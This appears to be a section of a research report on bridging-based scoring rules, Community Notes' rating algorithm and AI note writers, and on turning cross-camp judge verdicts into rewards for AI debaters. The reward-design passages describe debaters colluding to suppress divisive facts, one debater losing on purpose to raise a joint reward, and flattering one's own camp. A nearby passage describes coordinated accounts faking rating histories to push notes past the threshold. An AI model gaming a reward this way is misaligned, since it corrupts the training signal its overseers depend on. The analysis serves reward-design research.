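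The same score comes from splitting the panel by each of the other statements in turn, calculating 4*w*(1 − *w*)*ab* for each split, and averaging the results. This is the product *ab* multiplied by a factor for the groups' sizes, 4*w*(1 − *w*), which equals 1 for an even split and shrinks as the split becomes lopsided. For a faction of 3%, such as the residents who want to abolish the police entirely, the factor is about 0.12. Under an averaged product or minimum, the split between that faction and everyone else would count as much as an even one. Pairwise disagreement removes most of the faction's power to block an argument, and most of the protection for any minority that small.

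Blair and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only way to score a split that meets three conditions:

- The score depends on the number of approvers in each group and not on where the disapprovers are.
- For any two given groups, statements come out in the same order as under the product rule.
- When both groups approve at the same rate, halving that rate divides the score by four.

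A separate proof does not use the comparison to Polis. It replaces the requirement that the score match the product's order with two others. The score must be zero when only one group approves, and moving an approval from the group with more approvers to the group with fewer must raise the score in proportion to the gap between them.

These proofs show what a designer accepts by adopting the formula, but not whether the formula suits debates. Blair and colleagues accept that the score could just as naturally halve when both approval rates halve. That change leads to a different formula, pairwise disagreement divided by overall approval, which gives more weight to the variety of the approvers and less to their number. On a single party split, the size factor is the same for every argument, so pairwise disagreement and the product rank arguments identically. The size factor is useful only when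 the designer averages over many splits.

The averaging can be justified similarly. It follows if combining two sets of statements gives the size-weighted average of their separate scores, and if neither swapping the judges' names nor duplicating every judge changes the result.

### Tests on elections and consultations

Blair and colleagues compared three methods on real votes: pairwise disagreement, the minimum averaged over splits, and their version of the Polis method, which multiplies approval rates across clusters. In the 2002 French presidential election data, with 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, pairwise disagreement ranked Jospin first, while the averaged minimum and the Polis method both chose Chevènement. Either choice is defensible, because Jospin had higher approval (40% to 30%) but Chevènement's supporters disagreed more with one another about the other candidates. The Polis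 method's 2007 result is harder to defend, because Bayrou had both higher approval and more varied support than its winner.

The three methods' results differed less on three smaller datasets, each with 60 to 82 voters. Two came from groups of voters in a San Sebastián poster competition, and one came from voters choosing tutorials at a Czech university. All three methods produced the same winner in two of the datasets. In the third, from one of the poster groups, the Polis method picked an entry with 51% approval over one with 60% and more varied supporters.

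The Polis method also draws its groups differently, which can change individual comments' scores. On a Polis conversation with 371 comments, Blair and colleagues reproduced Polis's scores almost exactly when they used its groups. When they recomputed the groups and kept the product rule, the overall ranking stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.93), but at least one comment's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

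Blair and colleagues hid votes in the French data and ran 20 trials at each level of missing votes. Pairwise disagreement recovered the true winner most often overall, although in the 2002 data the averaged minimum recovered it no more often than the Polis method. They also tried six values of *p* under random deletion, from 1 down to minus infinity. All six preserved the full ranking about equally well, but in 2002 higher values tended to recover the winner more often. This may be because the minimum depends entirely on one group's estimated rate, so an error in that estimate affects it more than it would affect an average.

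Blair and colleagues also prove that the number of voters needed for an accurate score grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to add statements, but the guarantee is very loose. Suppose there are 50 statements, each with between 20% and 80% approval, and each voter has a 20% chance of voting on any one. Their bound then requires roughly 780 million voters to keep the error in a pairwise-disagreement score below 0.1 with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that current platforms may be unable to reach such numbers, so the case for using these scores on incomplete votes depends on the experiments.

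In the Seattle minimum-wage conversation, 339 people voted on 54 comments, casting 15.7% of the possible votes. Pairwise disagreement selected a comment saying that something must be done about income inequality and that the policy was an imperfect but good start. The comment had 72% approval, compared with 63% for the averaged minimum's choice and 59% for the Polis method's, but it was also the vaguest of the three. Blair and colleagues treat this case as descriptive because the votes weren't missing at random and there is no complete ranking to check against.

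According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), nobody had systematically compared how well bridging and other methods of selecting opinions achieve goals such as proportional representation and diversity.

### Three arguments under each rule

The table below uses the same panel of 70 L judges and 30 R judges. The jibe about uniforms gets 90% approval in L and 10% in R. A platitude, "Everyone in a crisis deserves the right kind of help," gets 55% in both camps. The argument that nurses have more training in mental illness gets 80% in L and 40% in R. The *p*-mean gives the camps equal weight, and pairwise disagreement uses only the party split.

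| Rule | Jibe (90% / 10%) | Platitude (55% / 55%) | Nurses' training (80% / 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled share | 0.66 | 0.55 | **0.68** |
| Equal-weight average | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.60** |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.30 | **0.32** |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.08 | 0.25 | **0.27** |
| *p*-mean with *p* = −1 | 0.18 | **0.55** | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.40 |

The pooled share doesn't protect the smaller camp. It scores the jibe almost as high as the training argument, and with 80 L judges and 20 R judges the jibe would win by 74% to 72%. The equal-weight average prevents this, but it lets high approval in one camp offset low approval in the other. If the jibe persuaded every L judge, it would tie with the platitude without persuading any more R judges.

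The product and pairwise disagreement both give the jibe a much lower score and still credit the training argument for its popularity in L. But they also let an argument win when 60% of R judges reject it. A designer who wants to reward only arguments that both camps accept would have to add a separate requirement, such as at least 50% approval in each camp.

The minimum ignores the approval rate in the more approving camp. The training argument would score 40% whether it persuaded 41% of L judges or all of them, and it loses to a platitude that gives no reason to prefer nurses over police. With *p* = −1, L's verdicts affect the score, but the platitude still wins narrowly. The winner changes near *p* = −0.5. Counting approvals cannot settle which side of that value to choose, so the designer must judge whether it is worse to reward a good reason that most of one camp rejects or a platitude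 that slightly more than half of each camp accepts.

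## How Community Notes learns the divide from ratings

The minimum, the product and the other rules combine verdicts from groups defined in advance. Community Notes on X instead infers who disagrees with whom from the ratings people give one another's notes, and it places each rater on a scale rather than in a camp. A debate designer who copied this method could score arguments across a political divide without asking judges about their politics.

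### From a written note to a published one

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on what was then Twitter. At first a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings said so, which a large group of like-minded raters could achieve on its own. The platform switched to a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), who compare raters' behaviour before and after the change in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), a team at Twitter, describe the new algorithm in *Birdwatch*. It works as follows:

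1. A contributor writes a short note on a post that seems misleading. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the current system records as 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. The software sets aside notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
3. It fits a model to the remaining ratings. The model gives each note a score, called its intercept, and the software uses the scores to label notes provisionally.
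4. It checks how often each rater's early ratings matched those labels and drops anyone who matched less than 66% of the time. Only ratings made before the label appeared count, so raters can't pass by copying the result.
5. It fits the model again without the dropped raters. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 appears under the post. A note at −0.08 or below is labelled "not helpful", and anything in between waits for more ratings.

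The filters on raters, which also exclude people who write many unhelpful notes, removed about half of the pilot's raters and ratings. On a debate panel, the same filter would discard judges who often disagree with the panel's final verdict. Some of these judges would be careless, but others might belong to a minority with a consistent view. A designer should therefore check how many judges each camp would lose before using the filter.

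The main settings seem to have changed little since 2022. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include X staff, still gives 0.40 as the usual threshold. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses the same penalties as the 2022 paper (0.15 on intercepts and 0.03 on factors) and says that these match X's open-source code.

### The parts of a predicted rating

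The model predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the overall mean, which is high if people generally tend to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency. A generous rater has a high value and a harsh one a low value.
- *i*ₙ is the note's intercept. It captures how helpful people find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoint would explain.
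- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the rater's factor and the note's factor, which are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

For example, suppose the mean and the rater's leniency are both 0.17, the note's intercept is 0.30 and the note's factor is 0.5. The model predicts a rating of 0.94 from a rater with a factor of 0.6 and 0.34 from an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.6, a difference due only to viewpoint.

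The ratings are the model's only data. The software starts with rough values for all the other numbers and adjusts them to shrink the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose two raters approve of the same twenty notes and a third rejects all of them. The model can reproduce this by giving the first two raters and the notes positive factors and the third rater a negative one. Swapping every sign would work just as well, so the sign alone doesn't indicate left or right. The scale lines up with politics on X because politics is the main thing raters disagree about, not because it is built into the model.

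The software also adds a penalty for large values, equal to 0.15 times the square of each intercept (including *μ* and *i*ᵤ) plus 0.03 times the square of each factor. Since the penalty's weight is five times as large for intercepts, the model explains as much of the ratings as it can through viewpoints. A note gets a high intercept only if viewpoints can't explain its support.

### A toy case with two camps

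We can work out a note's score by hand if we give every L rater a factor of +1 and every R rater a factor of −1, and set the overall mean and every rater's leniency to zero. This is a simplification, because the real system estimates all these numbers together and most of its rater factors lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose every L rater gives a note 1 and every R rater gives it 0. Without penalties, the model fits these ratings perfectly if *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, so the intercept and the factor are both 0.5. The note would clear the 0.40 threshold even though every R rater rejected it. More generally, if a share *a* of L raters and a share *b* of R raters approve, the intercept is their equal-weight average, (*a* + *b*)/2.

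Wojcik and colleagues apply the penalties once per rating. Adding them, with equal numbers of raters in each camp, makes the intercept the equal-weight average divided by 1.15. The polarised note's intercept drops from 0.50 to 0.43, which still clears the threshold.

The overall mean and leniency keep the polarised note's intercept low. In their simulations, Selvam and colleagues hold both at 0.17, the population average. The model's baseline prediction for any note is therefore 0.34, and the intercept reflects only approval above that baseline. The polarised note's average rating of 0.50 is 0.16 above the baseline, which gives an intercept of 0.14.

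| Who approves | No penalties, baseline 0 | Penalties, baseline 0 | Penalties, baseline 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of L, none of R | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 60% of L, 60% of R | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 80% of L, 40% of R | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 90% of L, 70% of R | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| All of L, and no R rater has voted | No single answer | 0.16 | 0.11 |

With the realistic baseline, a note needs an equal-weight average of 80% approval to reach 0.40. Approval in one camp can't exceed 100%, so approval in the other must be at least 60%. A strict threshold on an average therefore has some of the same effect as the minimum rule.

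The second and third rows have the approval rates of the emergency-department and nurses' training arguments. Both arguments get the same intercept, although 60% of R judges reject the training argument, and neither would be published as a note. A debater rewarded with the raw intercept, without the threshold, would have no more reason to win over a hostile camp than one rewarded with the equal-weight average.

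The unequal penalties matter most in the last row, where all the ratings come from one side. Without penalties, the model fits the ratings equally well whether L raters like the note because it is good (*i*ₙ = 1, *f*ₙ = 0) or because it suits their views (*i*ₙ = 0, *f*ₙ = 1). With penalties, the solution with the lowest loss has a factor five times as large as the intercept, so the model attributes most of the support to viewpoint. If both penalties were 0.15, the model would split the support evenly between the two, and the intercept would be 0.31 instead of 0.11.

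This protection is weaker when the raters are closer to the centre. If the L raters had factors of 0.5, their unanimous support would give the note an intercept of about 0.28, because the model attributes less of a moderate rater's approval to viewpoint.

Having more raters on one side makes little difference to the intercept as long as both sides vote. On the panel of 70 L judges and 30 R judges, the jibe about uniforms had 66% pooled approval. Its intercept with the realistic baseline is 0.14, the same to two decimal places as on an evenly split panel.

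The sources apply the penalties differently. Andreou and Sirivianos apply them once per note, so they barely affect the intercept of a note with hundreds of ratings from both sides. Selvam and colleagues say that X's live system scales them by the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset, which pulls notes with few ratings harder toward zero. If the average were 100 ratings, a note with 20 "helpful" ratings, split evenly between the camps, would score 0.38 and not yet be shown. With 100 such ratings, it would score 0.57. In all three versions, one-sided support still moves the factor five times as far as the intercept, at least when the raters are at +1 or −1.

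### Survey tests of the notes it selects

In the pilot's first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes. Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm on these data and then tested it by surveying Twitter users who weren't in the programme. One group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, another saw it with a note, and both said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with the note and said whether the note was helpful.

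The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes, which the team drew from the top choices of eight candidate algorithms. People who saw a note chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that passed the old 84% rule. Compared with the baselines, about three percentage points more Democrats and ten points more Republicans found the new algorithm's notes helpful.

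But the team used this survey to choose its algorithm, so the chosen one may have won partly by luck. The April 2022 survey, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, is a fairer test of the finished system. It found a smaller reduction in agreement, about 26%, with no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The effect may also have been smaller because this survey included notes that scored too low for publication. The survey tested only the new algorithm's choices, so it can't confirm the advantage over the old rule.

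In April, 64% of respondents found the selected notes helpful. Nearly 80% of Democrats did, compared with close to half of Republicans. So contributors from both sides can find a note helpful even when it appeals much more to one party among the public.

The survey's wording also affected the results. Respondents who saw a note were less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, but the note had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a claim is wrong and still call the tweet accurate because it speaks to a "larger truth". A designer who wants to know whether a debate changed a judge's mind about injury figures should ask about the figures themselves.

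In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who could not. The notes therefore affected behaviour outside a survey, but the experiment did not compare them with notes chosen by a different rule.

### Whether one scale captures the divide

This model represents each rater's viewpoint as a single number. The pilot team tried adding a second, but it only cut the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one. They expected to add more as the data grew, but the production system still uses one.

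Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint factor is enough by refitting the model to X's public data. They hid 2% of the ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of factors predicted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint factor, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Adding a second factor improves predictions noticeably, but adding a third makes almost no difference.

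They interpret the first axis as left–right politics and cite a supporting comparison with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. To check that the second axis wasn't just reflecting the topic of a note, they estimated raters' positions without notes on those two topics and predicted how the same people rated the excluded notes. The second axis improved those predictions more than the first did.

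This is good evidence that a second kind of disagreement exists, but weaker evidence about what it is. The second axis from the topic test correlated about equally with both axes of the main model. Andreou and Sirivianos did not directly measure anyone's trust in institutions, and they say that part of the axis may reflect region or language.

A single scale can miss a divide that exists within both camps. Suppose that in the ambulance-or-police debate, an argument for medical teams relies on figures from the city health department. Half of each camp trusts the department, and 90% of those people approve of the argument, compared with 30% of the rest. Approval is then 60% in both camps, so on a party scale the argument looks just like the one about officers waiting in emergency departments. A second factor would show that its support comes mostly from people who trust officials.

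Real notes that divide raters on a second axis, but not politically, often stay unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos studied notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding a second factor to the model wouldn't get the more divisive notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts are low with either one factor or two. Some may simply be less helpful.

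A designer who adds an axis must therefore also choose whether to require agreement across both divides or accept it across either one. Requiring both would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting either would be looser. In factual debates, the stricter rule would let people who distrust official statistics block any argument that cites them. The looser rule would accept an argument that persuades both people who trust institutions and people who don't, even if they all belonged to the same party.

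The refit also supports grouping judges into camps by party. Raters with at least 50 ratings form two clusters on the first axis but are spread continuously along the second. Splitting judges into two groups by trust in institutions would therefore mean drawing a line through the middle of a continuous range.

A small number of people supply much of the data that defines these axes. The most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, and the top 10% cast 61.5%. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined all public notes and ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that the most active contributors are selective about what they rate and much more politically polarised than contributors as a whole. A debate designer can avoid this by paying every judge to rate the same number of debates and choosing which debates each one sees.

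### Coordinated raters

A rater's position depends entirely on past ratings, so people can fake it. Selvam and colleagues studied how a group of accounts could build rating histories that make them look like political opponents, then all support the same note. The model would treat this as agreement across the divide. In simulations on X's historical data, fewer than ten extra ratings could move as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold.

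That figure applies to the core model alone, without X's other safeguards or the ordinary contributors who would see a newly published note and might vote it down again. But it shows that a learned divide has a weakness that party labels from a verified voter file would not have. The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's intercept, because the intercept depends on a fitted line that one unusual rating can tilt.

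The paper names several defences that X uses. X checks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds a note back if its score drops too far. Finally, it requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero, although accounts that have already faked their positions can easily meet this requirement.

X added a further defence as part of this research. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, calculates a second score from those ratings alone, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't easily get around this because they don't control which notes X asks them to rate.

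Debate panels would face less of this risk if the designer recruited the judges, verified who they are and assigned them to debates at random. An open panel that lets volunteers choose their debates would have the same problem as Community Notes.

### Where the system stands in late 2026

X publishes the algorithm's code and the rating data. The current system is more complicated than the 2022 version. Andreou and Sirivianos list additional models for particular topics and groups of raters, each with a single viewpoint factor. X also does not publish any note whose viewpoint factor is 0.5 or more from zero. In the toy case with raters at +0.5 and −0.5, the fully polarised note would have a factor of about 0.89 and fail both this test and the intercept threshold.

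Meta has adopted the approach for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the feature has fully launched only in the United States, where it replaced professional fact-checking. Meta has begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries but does not yet publish notes there. Contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count.

Selvam and colleagues say that Meta's algorithm is also based on matrix factorisation, a type of model that explains a table of ratings with factors like these. They say TikTok and Google have similar systems. Outsiders can't examine these systems as closely as X's. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said that neither Meta nor TikTok had published its algorithm or rating data.

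The monitoring company NewsGuard examined 189 X posts with false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections and found notes on only 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed Meta's election notes in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* and concluded that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals.

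The biggest recent change on X is that AI systems now write many of the notes. R Street, a US think tank, reports in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Their share rose to 12.7% in the final month. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, gives a headline figure on its *AI Community Notes tracker* page that appears to be more recent, with eight bots writing half of X's notes.

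X showed 18.0% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. For political notes, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. These gaps don't prove that AI systems write better notes about the same posts, because AI writers choose which posts to annotate and can only submit notes that call a post misleading. Among human notes, 17.6% say the post is not misleading. Most notes of both kinds never get enough ratings, or enough agreement across viewpoints, to receive a verdict.

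Human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit and raises the limit for writers whose notes succeed more often. Developers therefore have a reason to build systems that write whatever raters from both sides will approve. This is one of the closest real-world parallels to AI debaters working for a cross-camp score. However, an AI note writer has no opponent to point out its mistakes, and a larger quota is a much looser incentive than a training reward.

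*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), a first-hand account of running one of these writers, found that an accurate, neutrally worded correction was not guaranteed to be published. The bot drafts notes about election rumours by having several models check one another's work, and its operator approves each note before raters see it.

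## Turning judges' verdicts into a reward for each debater

Raters on Community Notes judge each note on its own, so two notes under the same post can both succeed. X also sets each AI writer's daily quota separately, so one writer's success doesn't reduce another's quota. Miller and colleagues explain that the quota depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes with "helpful" status minus the number with "not helpful" status, divided by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

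Each judge sides with either debater A or debater B, so B's support in each camp is the share of judges that A doesn't win. Rules that work for notes can therefore fail for debates.

### How the minimum and the product collapse into the average

Let *a* be the share of L judges who side with A, and *b* the share of R judges who do. B's shares are then 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. Suppose the designer scores each debater by the minimum rule. A's reward is its score minus B's, and B's reward is the negative of that, which keeps the contest zero-sum. The algebra below was worked out for this report and doesn't come from a published source.

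B's weaker camp is always A's stronger one, so B's score, min(1 − *a*, 1 − *b*), equals 1 − max(*a*, *b*). A therefore receives

min(*a*, *b*) + max(*a*, *b*) − 1 = *a* + *b* − 1

The product rule gives the same payment:

*ab* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *ab* − 1 + *a* + *b* − *ab* = *a* + *b* − 1

Subtracting B's equal-weight average, 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, from A's, (*a* + *b*)/2, also gives *a* + *b* − 1. With two camps and a zero-sum reward, the three rules are therefore identical, and the minimum and the product lose the property that made them worth using.

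For example, suppose A wins 90% of L judges and 20% of R judges. A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.10 under the minimum rule, and they score 0.18 and 0.08 under the product rule. Under either rule, A's reward is the difference, 0.10, the same as for winning 55% of both camps.

For a single note, the minimum rule gives no credit for extra support in the camp that already likes it. In a debate, however, A can gain by flattering its own side, because every L judge who joins A also leaves B, and L is the camp that limits B's score. If A raises its L support from 90% to 95%, its own score stays at 0.20, but B's falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and A's reward rises to 0.15.

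A more sophisticated formula won't fix this. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, then *a* > 1 − *b* and *b* > 1 − *a*, so A's support in each camp exceeds B's support in the opposite camp. Any score that treats the camps alike and rises with approval must then put A ahead. The formula can only change the size of the reward, and some formulas give a larger reward for dividing the judges. With the geometric mean, A receives 0.14 for the 90–20 split and 0.10 for 55% in both camps, although the average support is the same.

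Like the average, the collapsed reward still protects a smaller camp. On a panel of 70 L judges and 30 R judges, the jibe about uniforms would earn 0, compared with 0.32 under a pooled vote.

With three camps the rules come apart, though not in a helpful way. In each row below, A's average support is 60%.

| Support for A in three camps | Payment by average | Payment by minimum | Payment by product |
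|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 80%, 80%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 100%, 40%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Under both the minimum and product rules, A's reward is lower if one camp rejects it heavily, as it should be under a bridging rule. But A's reward is highest when it wins every judge in one camp and narrowly loses the other two, because B then has no support in the camp A won. Under the minimum rule, the middle camp's verdict doesn't affect the reward.

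### Paying each debater its own minimum

The subtraction causes the collapse, so a designer could drop it and give A a reward of min(*a*, *b*) and B a reward of min(1 − *a*, 1 − *b*). When *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, A gets 0.20 and B gets 0.10. A can now raise its reward only by persuading more R judges, and B only by persuading more L judges, because each debater's reward depends on the camp where it is weaker.

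The two rewards add up to 1 − |*a* − *b*|, where |*a* − *b*| is the gap between the camps. The total is 0.30 in this example and would be 1 if the camps split the same way, whoever won. So the contest is no longer zero-sum, and the debaters gain jointly by narrowing the gap. They might do this by finding reasons that both camps respect, or by colluding to avoid whatever divides the judges, including relevant facts. Collusion is a particular worry when both debaters are copies of one model that has trained on thousands of these games.

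The opponent also has less reason to expose flaws. Suppose B notices an error in A's cost estimate that only R judges would care about. Pointing it out might cut A's R support from 20% to 10%, but B's reward would stay at 0.10 because L judges limit it. In ordinary debate, B gains from any flaw it can get a judge to notice, and Irving and colleagues' original argument for debate depends on that incentive.

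Rewarding each debater with its own product creates a different incentive problem. The two rewards then add up to *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the chance that a random L judge and a random R judge agree. This sum is highest when every judge picks the same debater, so the pair could maximize it by having one debater lose on purpose.

A compromise is to subtract only a fraction λ of the opponent's minimum. When A is stronger in L, an extra point in L then raises A's reward by λ times as much as an extra point in R. With λ = 0.25, if A scores 90% in L and 20% in R, A receives 0.175 and B receives 0.05. The two rewards add up to (1 − λ) times the sum of the debaters' minimums, so a larger λ reduces what they can gain by colluding, but it also increases the reward for flattering one's own camp. No experiment indicates what value of λ would work.

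### Paying for movement that both camps share

A designer who wants to keep the contest zero-sum can ask judges for their views before the debate as well as after it. The shared-shift rule, an illustrative rule constructed here, uses the change in each camp's support for A's answer:

- If support rises in both camps, A receives the smaller rise and B loses the same amount.
- If it falls in both, B receives the smaller fall and A loses the same amount.
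- If the camps move in opposite directions, or one doesn't move, neither debater receives anything.

Suppose L judges start at 80% for medical teams and R judges at 20%. The jibe about uniforms moves them to 90% and 10%, so A gets no reward for it. The argument about officers waiting in emergency departments moves them to 84% and 28%, and A gets a reward of 0.04. The rule still can't favour a debater who lost ground on average, but it can withhold the reward when a debater gains in only one camp.

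The rule's main drawback is that it gives no reward for some useful debates. If good evidence takes L from 80% to 65% and R from 20% to 35%, both camps have become less certain and the gap has shrunk by half, yet neither debater earns anything. The same happens if L already accepts a fact and the debate corrects R. Even when L does move, a camp that starts at 95% can rise by only five points, which caps A's reward at 0.05.

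Small changes in judges' views are also hard to measure. If individual judges' changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average change of 25 judges has a standard error of 4 points, as large as the whole reward for the emergency-department argument. Shared shift therefore needs larger panels than a simple verdict does. Judges might also misreport their starting views, for example by claiming to oppose an answer they already favour so that they appear to be won over. It would be wise to collect these views before judges know which debate they will see.

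### Rating arguments separately, or declaring no winner

Judges can approve of an argument without accepting its conclusion. If they rate each debater's case on its own scale, A's ratings no longer determine B's. The designer can then score each case by its rating in the less approving camp and reward each debater with its own score minus its opponent's, without the collapse.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected ratings that suggest how this might work. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on political issues and then for their approval of AI answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across 20 issues, answers written from the liberal side averaged 0.75 among people on that side and 0.47 among their opponents. Answers from the conservative side averaged 0.74 and 0.48. If these answers were two debaters' cases and each debater's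 reward were the lower of its two ratings, the rewards would be 0.47 and 0.48, so neither debater would earn much from writing only for its own supporters.

But answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 and 0.69, so a debater rewarded on ratings could gain about 0.20 by including a paragraph for its opponent's side. That suits Stray and colleagues, who were looking for neutral answers. They considered only answers on the Pareto frontier, where no other answer was more popular with one side without being less popular with the other, and chose the one with the smallest gap in approval. On 60% of issues, this was the two-sided answer. In a debate, however, each debater is supposed to make the best case for one answer and leave the objections to its opponent.

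The ratings also depend partly on whose side the argument takes. Stray and colleagues asked about approval, fairness, bias and several other qualities, and found that the answers correlated strongly. On moving police funding to social services, liberals gave the two-sided answer 14% less approval than the one that took their side. Asking whether an answer is "fair", instead of whether people approve of it, can reduce this effect. Averaged over all the issues, fairness ratings were no more than 2% lower for a two-sided answer than for a one-sided answer that people agreed with, while approval was just under 10% lower.

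A bigger problem is that a debater may earn a high rating by arguing very well for a wrong answer to the original question. A reward based only on argument quality gives it no direct reason to choose the right one.

The remaining option is to allow debates with no winner. A wins if it has a majority in both camps, B wins if B has a majority in both, and otherwise both receive zero. This rule is easy to explain and keeps the contest zero-sum. If A has 90% support in one camp and 20% in the other, there is no winner. But if A starts with 80% and 20%, it could raise its R support from 20% to 49% and still receive zero. Most early training debates on partisan questions would probably end without a winner, and the debaters would learn little from them. A debater that expects to lose would also have a reason to provoke a split between the camps.

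### Verdict, movement or quality

The table compares these rewards for a question on which support for A's answer starts at 80% in L and 20% in R. Positive numbers are gains for A, and B loses the same amount except in the own-minimum column.

| Final support for A (L / R) | Difference in minimums | Own minimum (A and B) | Shared shift | Majority in both camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0 | No winner |
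| 84% / 28% | 0.12 | 0.28 and 0.16 | 0.04 | No winner |
| 65% / 35% | 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0 | No winner |
| 55% / 55% | 0.10 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | A wins |
| 90% / 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.10 | A wins |

In the fourth row, A ends with a majority in both camps, but L judges have moved 25 points away from its answer. A rule based on final verdicts counts this as a win for A, while shared shift counts it as two camps moving in opposite directions.

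If debaters choose their own answers, the way the reward is measured also affects which answers they pick. Suppose 90% of both camps already hold a view. Under the difference in minimums, a debater who adopts that view starts with a lead of 0.80. Under shared shift, that debater can gain at most 0.10, while an opponent arguing the unpopular view can gain up to 0.90. Rewarding verdicts therefore encourages debaters to pick popular answers, while rewarding movement encourages them to pick answers that few judges already hold. Assigning answers at random removes both incentives during training, but then the debaters don't learn which answer to choose.

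For partisan questions, shared shift seems the best starting point, because it still gives the opponent a reason to attack and gives debaters some credit before a camp's majority changes sides. The designer could also have judges rate the arguments in the same sessions, and use the ratings to check for debaters that move judges with arguments both camps consider unfair. On questions where one camp is already right, a reward based on shared shift would need a separate measure of accuracy.

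### Language models trained on ratings from both sides

Researchers have trained language models to write single texts that appeal to people who disagree. In an early example, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, as a score, how much a person would agree with a statement given that person's written opinion. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 consensus statements for a small group, and the software picked the one with the best combined score.

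Bakker and colleagues combined the scores with formulas equivalent to the *p*-means, counting each person as a group of one. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of a prompted model more than 70% of the time. But a separate experiment found no reliable difference between the formulas in average or minimum agreement. The formula may matter less when it is only used to pick among 16 drafts than when a model trains against it for thousands of rounds.

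*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, using a separate reward model for each group and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. However, it averages each group's reward over all questions before taking the minimum. A model that wrote one answer with 90% approval in L and 10% in R, and another with the reverse, would score 50% even though neither answer won approval from most judges in both camps. For debate, the designer should calculate the cross-camp score for each debate first and then average the scores.

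The proposal closest to Community Notes is reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), from Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how various types of rater would rate a draft note, and the software would use these predictions to calculate the note's expected intercept. That number would be the reward. Without a threshold, it would share the weakness of an equal-weight average. Li and colleagues expect that simply maximising the intercept would produce bland notes, and they suggest extra rewards for novel styles and lines of research. They report no experiment. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, RLCF, for a method that learns from citations and involves no rival camps.)

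Li and colleagues also suggest using debate, with one AI system attacking a note and another defending it before human raters decide. The raters' cross-camp verdict would apply to the note, and the debaters would only assist.
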